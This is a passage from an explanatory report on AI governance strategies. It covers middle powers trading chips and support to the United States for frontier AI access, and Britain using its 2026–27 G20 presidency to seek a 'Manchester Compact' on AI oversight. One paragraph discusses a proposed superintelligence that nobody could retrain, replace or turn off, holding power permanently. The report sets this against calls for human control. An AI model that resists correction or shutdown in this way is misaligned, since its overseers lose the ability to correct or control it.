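### Supporting the United States in return for guarantees

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, advises middle powers to bargain by offering the United States the help it already wants in staying ahead of China. Its advice is mainly for Britain, European countries, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They would supply chips and give diplomatic and military support. In return, their companies could buy frontier AI on the same terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get comparable access.

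They could make the promise harder to break by hosting data centres for American labs, buying shares in the labs and becoming such large customers that cutting them off would be expensive. They would also need an alternative, and Forethought suggests building a relationship with China and ultimately threatening to sell it the chips and chipmaking machines that now help the United States. In Nash's terms, a Chinese offer would improve their fallback. Much later, allies might even demand the means to destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access.

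If the United States still became dominant, middle powers would ask it to build a superintelligence that refused to help anyone overpower them. Forethought itself acknowledges that this promise would bind a future president only if nobody could retrain, replace or turn off the system. The United States would have to give up power permanently to an AI, and its allies would struggle to verify this. The signatories of the Call for Control want almost the opposite, since they insist on human control.

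The plan works only if the United States needs its allies more than it minds sharing its models, and if their threat to turn to China is credible. Taiwan could hardly make that threat, because China claims it as its own territory. Middle powers would also have to bargain soon, because an American lead in AI would make their help less valuable.

The proposal might do little for safety even if it worked. Better access lets a country repair its computers, but selling more equipment to China could intensify the race. Forethought lists pressure for a slowdown as a possible benefit of stronger middle powers, and fiercer competition as a risk. Small states have no part in the main exchange, but they might offer the United States their UN votes or buy access together. Neither would give them much say over how a lab trains its models.

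### Britain's G20 presidency

Another option is to use a forum where both superpowers already have seats. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a December comment for Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on preventing loss of control of AI, but needs the support of the United States and China. The G20's members account for about 85% of world GDP and two thirds of the world's population (Stimson Center, *G20 and Global Governance Innovation E Consultation Synthesis Report*, 2026). That is far more than the Conjecture and ControlAI treaty requires, but the G20 works by consensus and can't pass binding rules.

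Britain takes over from the United States in December 2026 and will host the next summit in Manchester in November 2027, as Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, reported. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four aims:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
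2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Incident reports and independent checks are specific enough to negotiate, and would burden a lab much less than a cap on training. In a transcript published in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister suggested that the experts might work inside the labs. Burnham also called the aims "guardrails" and credited the word to Trump. Britain's AI Security Institute planned to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit in December. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, describes agreement on technical standards as Britain's first task.

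Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) explains why Britain might manage this. It has strong safety researchers, talks to both superpowers, and has ties to many poorer countries through the Commonwealth. But the American position is a serious obstacle. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026) reported in September that Washington would press G20 members not to create new oversight bodies. Later that month, Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026) described Trump as rejecting Burnham's push for global rules, even as Britain announced an AI defence partnership with the United States. Britain could try to avoid the objection to new bodies by relying on existing national testing institutes, but it may find it awkward to press a partner whose technology it needs.

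The compact would need consent from both Washington and Beijing, standards precise enough for an outsider to apply, and labs willing to admit evaluators. To enforce the standards, governments would have to write them into their own laws. If the superpowers refuse, Britain could still prepare for a time when they are more willing. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argued in March that the economics and politics of AI made coordination nearly impossible, and recommended preparing proposals that governments could adopt after a crisis. Waiting for an AI catastrophe would be a terrible way to get an agreement, but the medicines coalition did benefit from having a text ready in 2001.

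Small states have little formal influence in the G20. The African Union has one seat for its 55 members, and Caribbean and Pacific islands have no equivalent. But hosts usually invite guests, and more than half of the Commonwealth's 56 members are small states, so Britain could invite a few of them to speak for the rest. Burnham has offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, which could help a government that can't test models itself. The guests could ask to change the compact so that a lab must report an incident to the country it harmed, even if that country is outside the G20.
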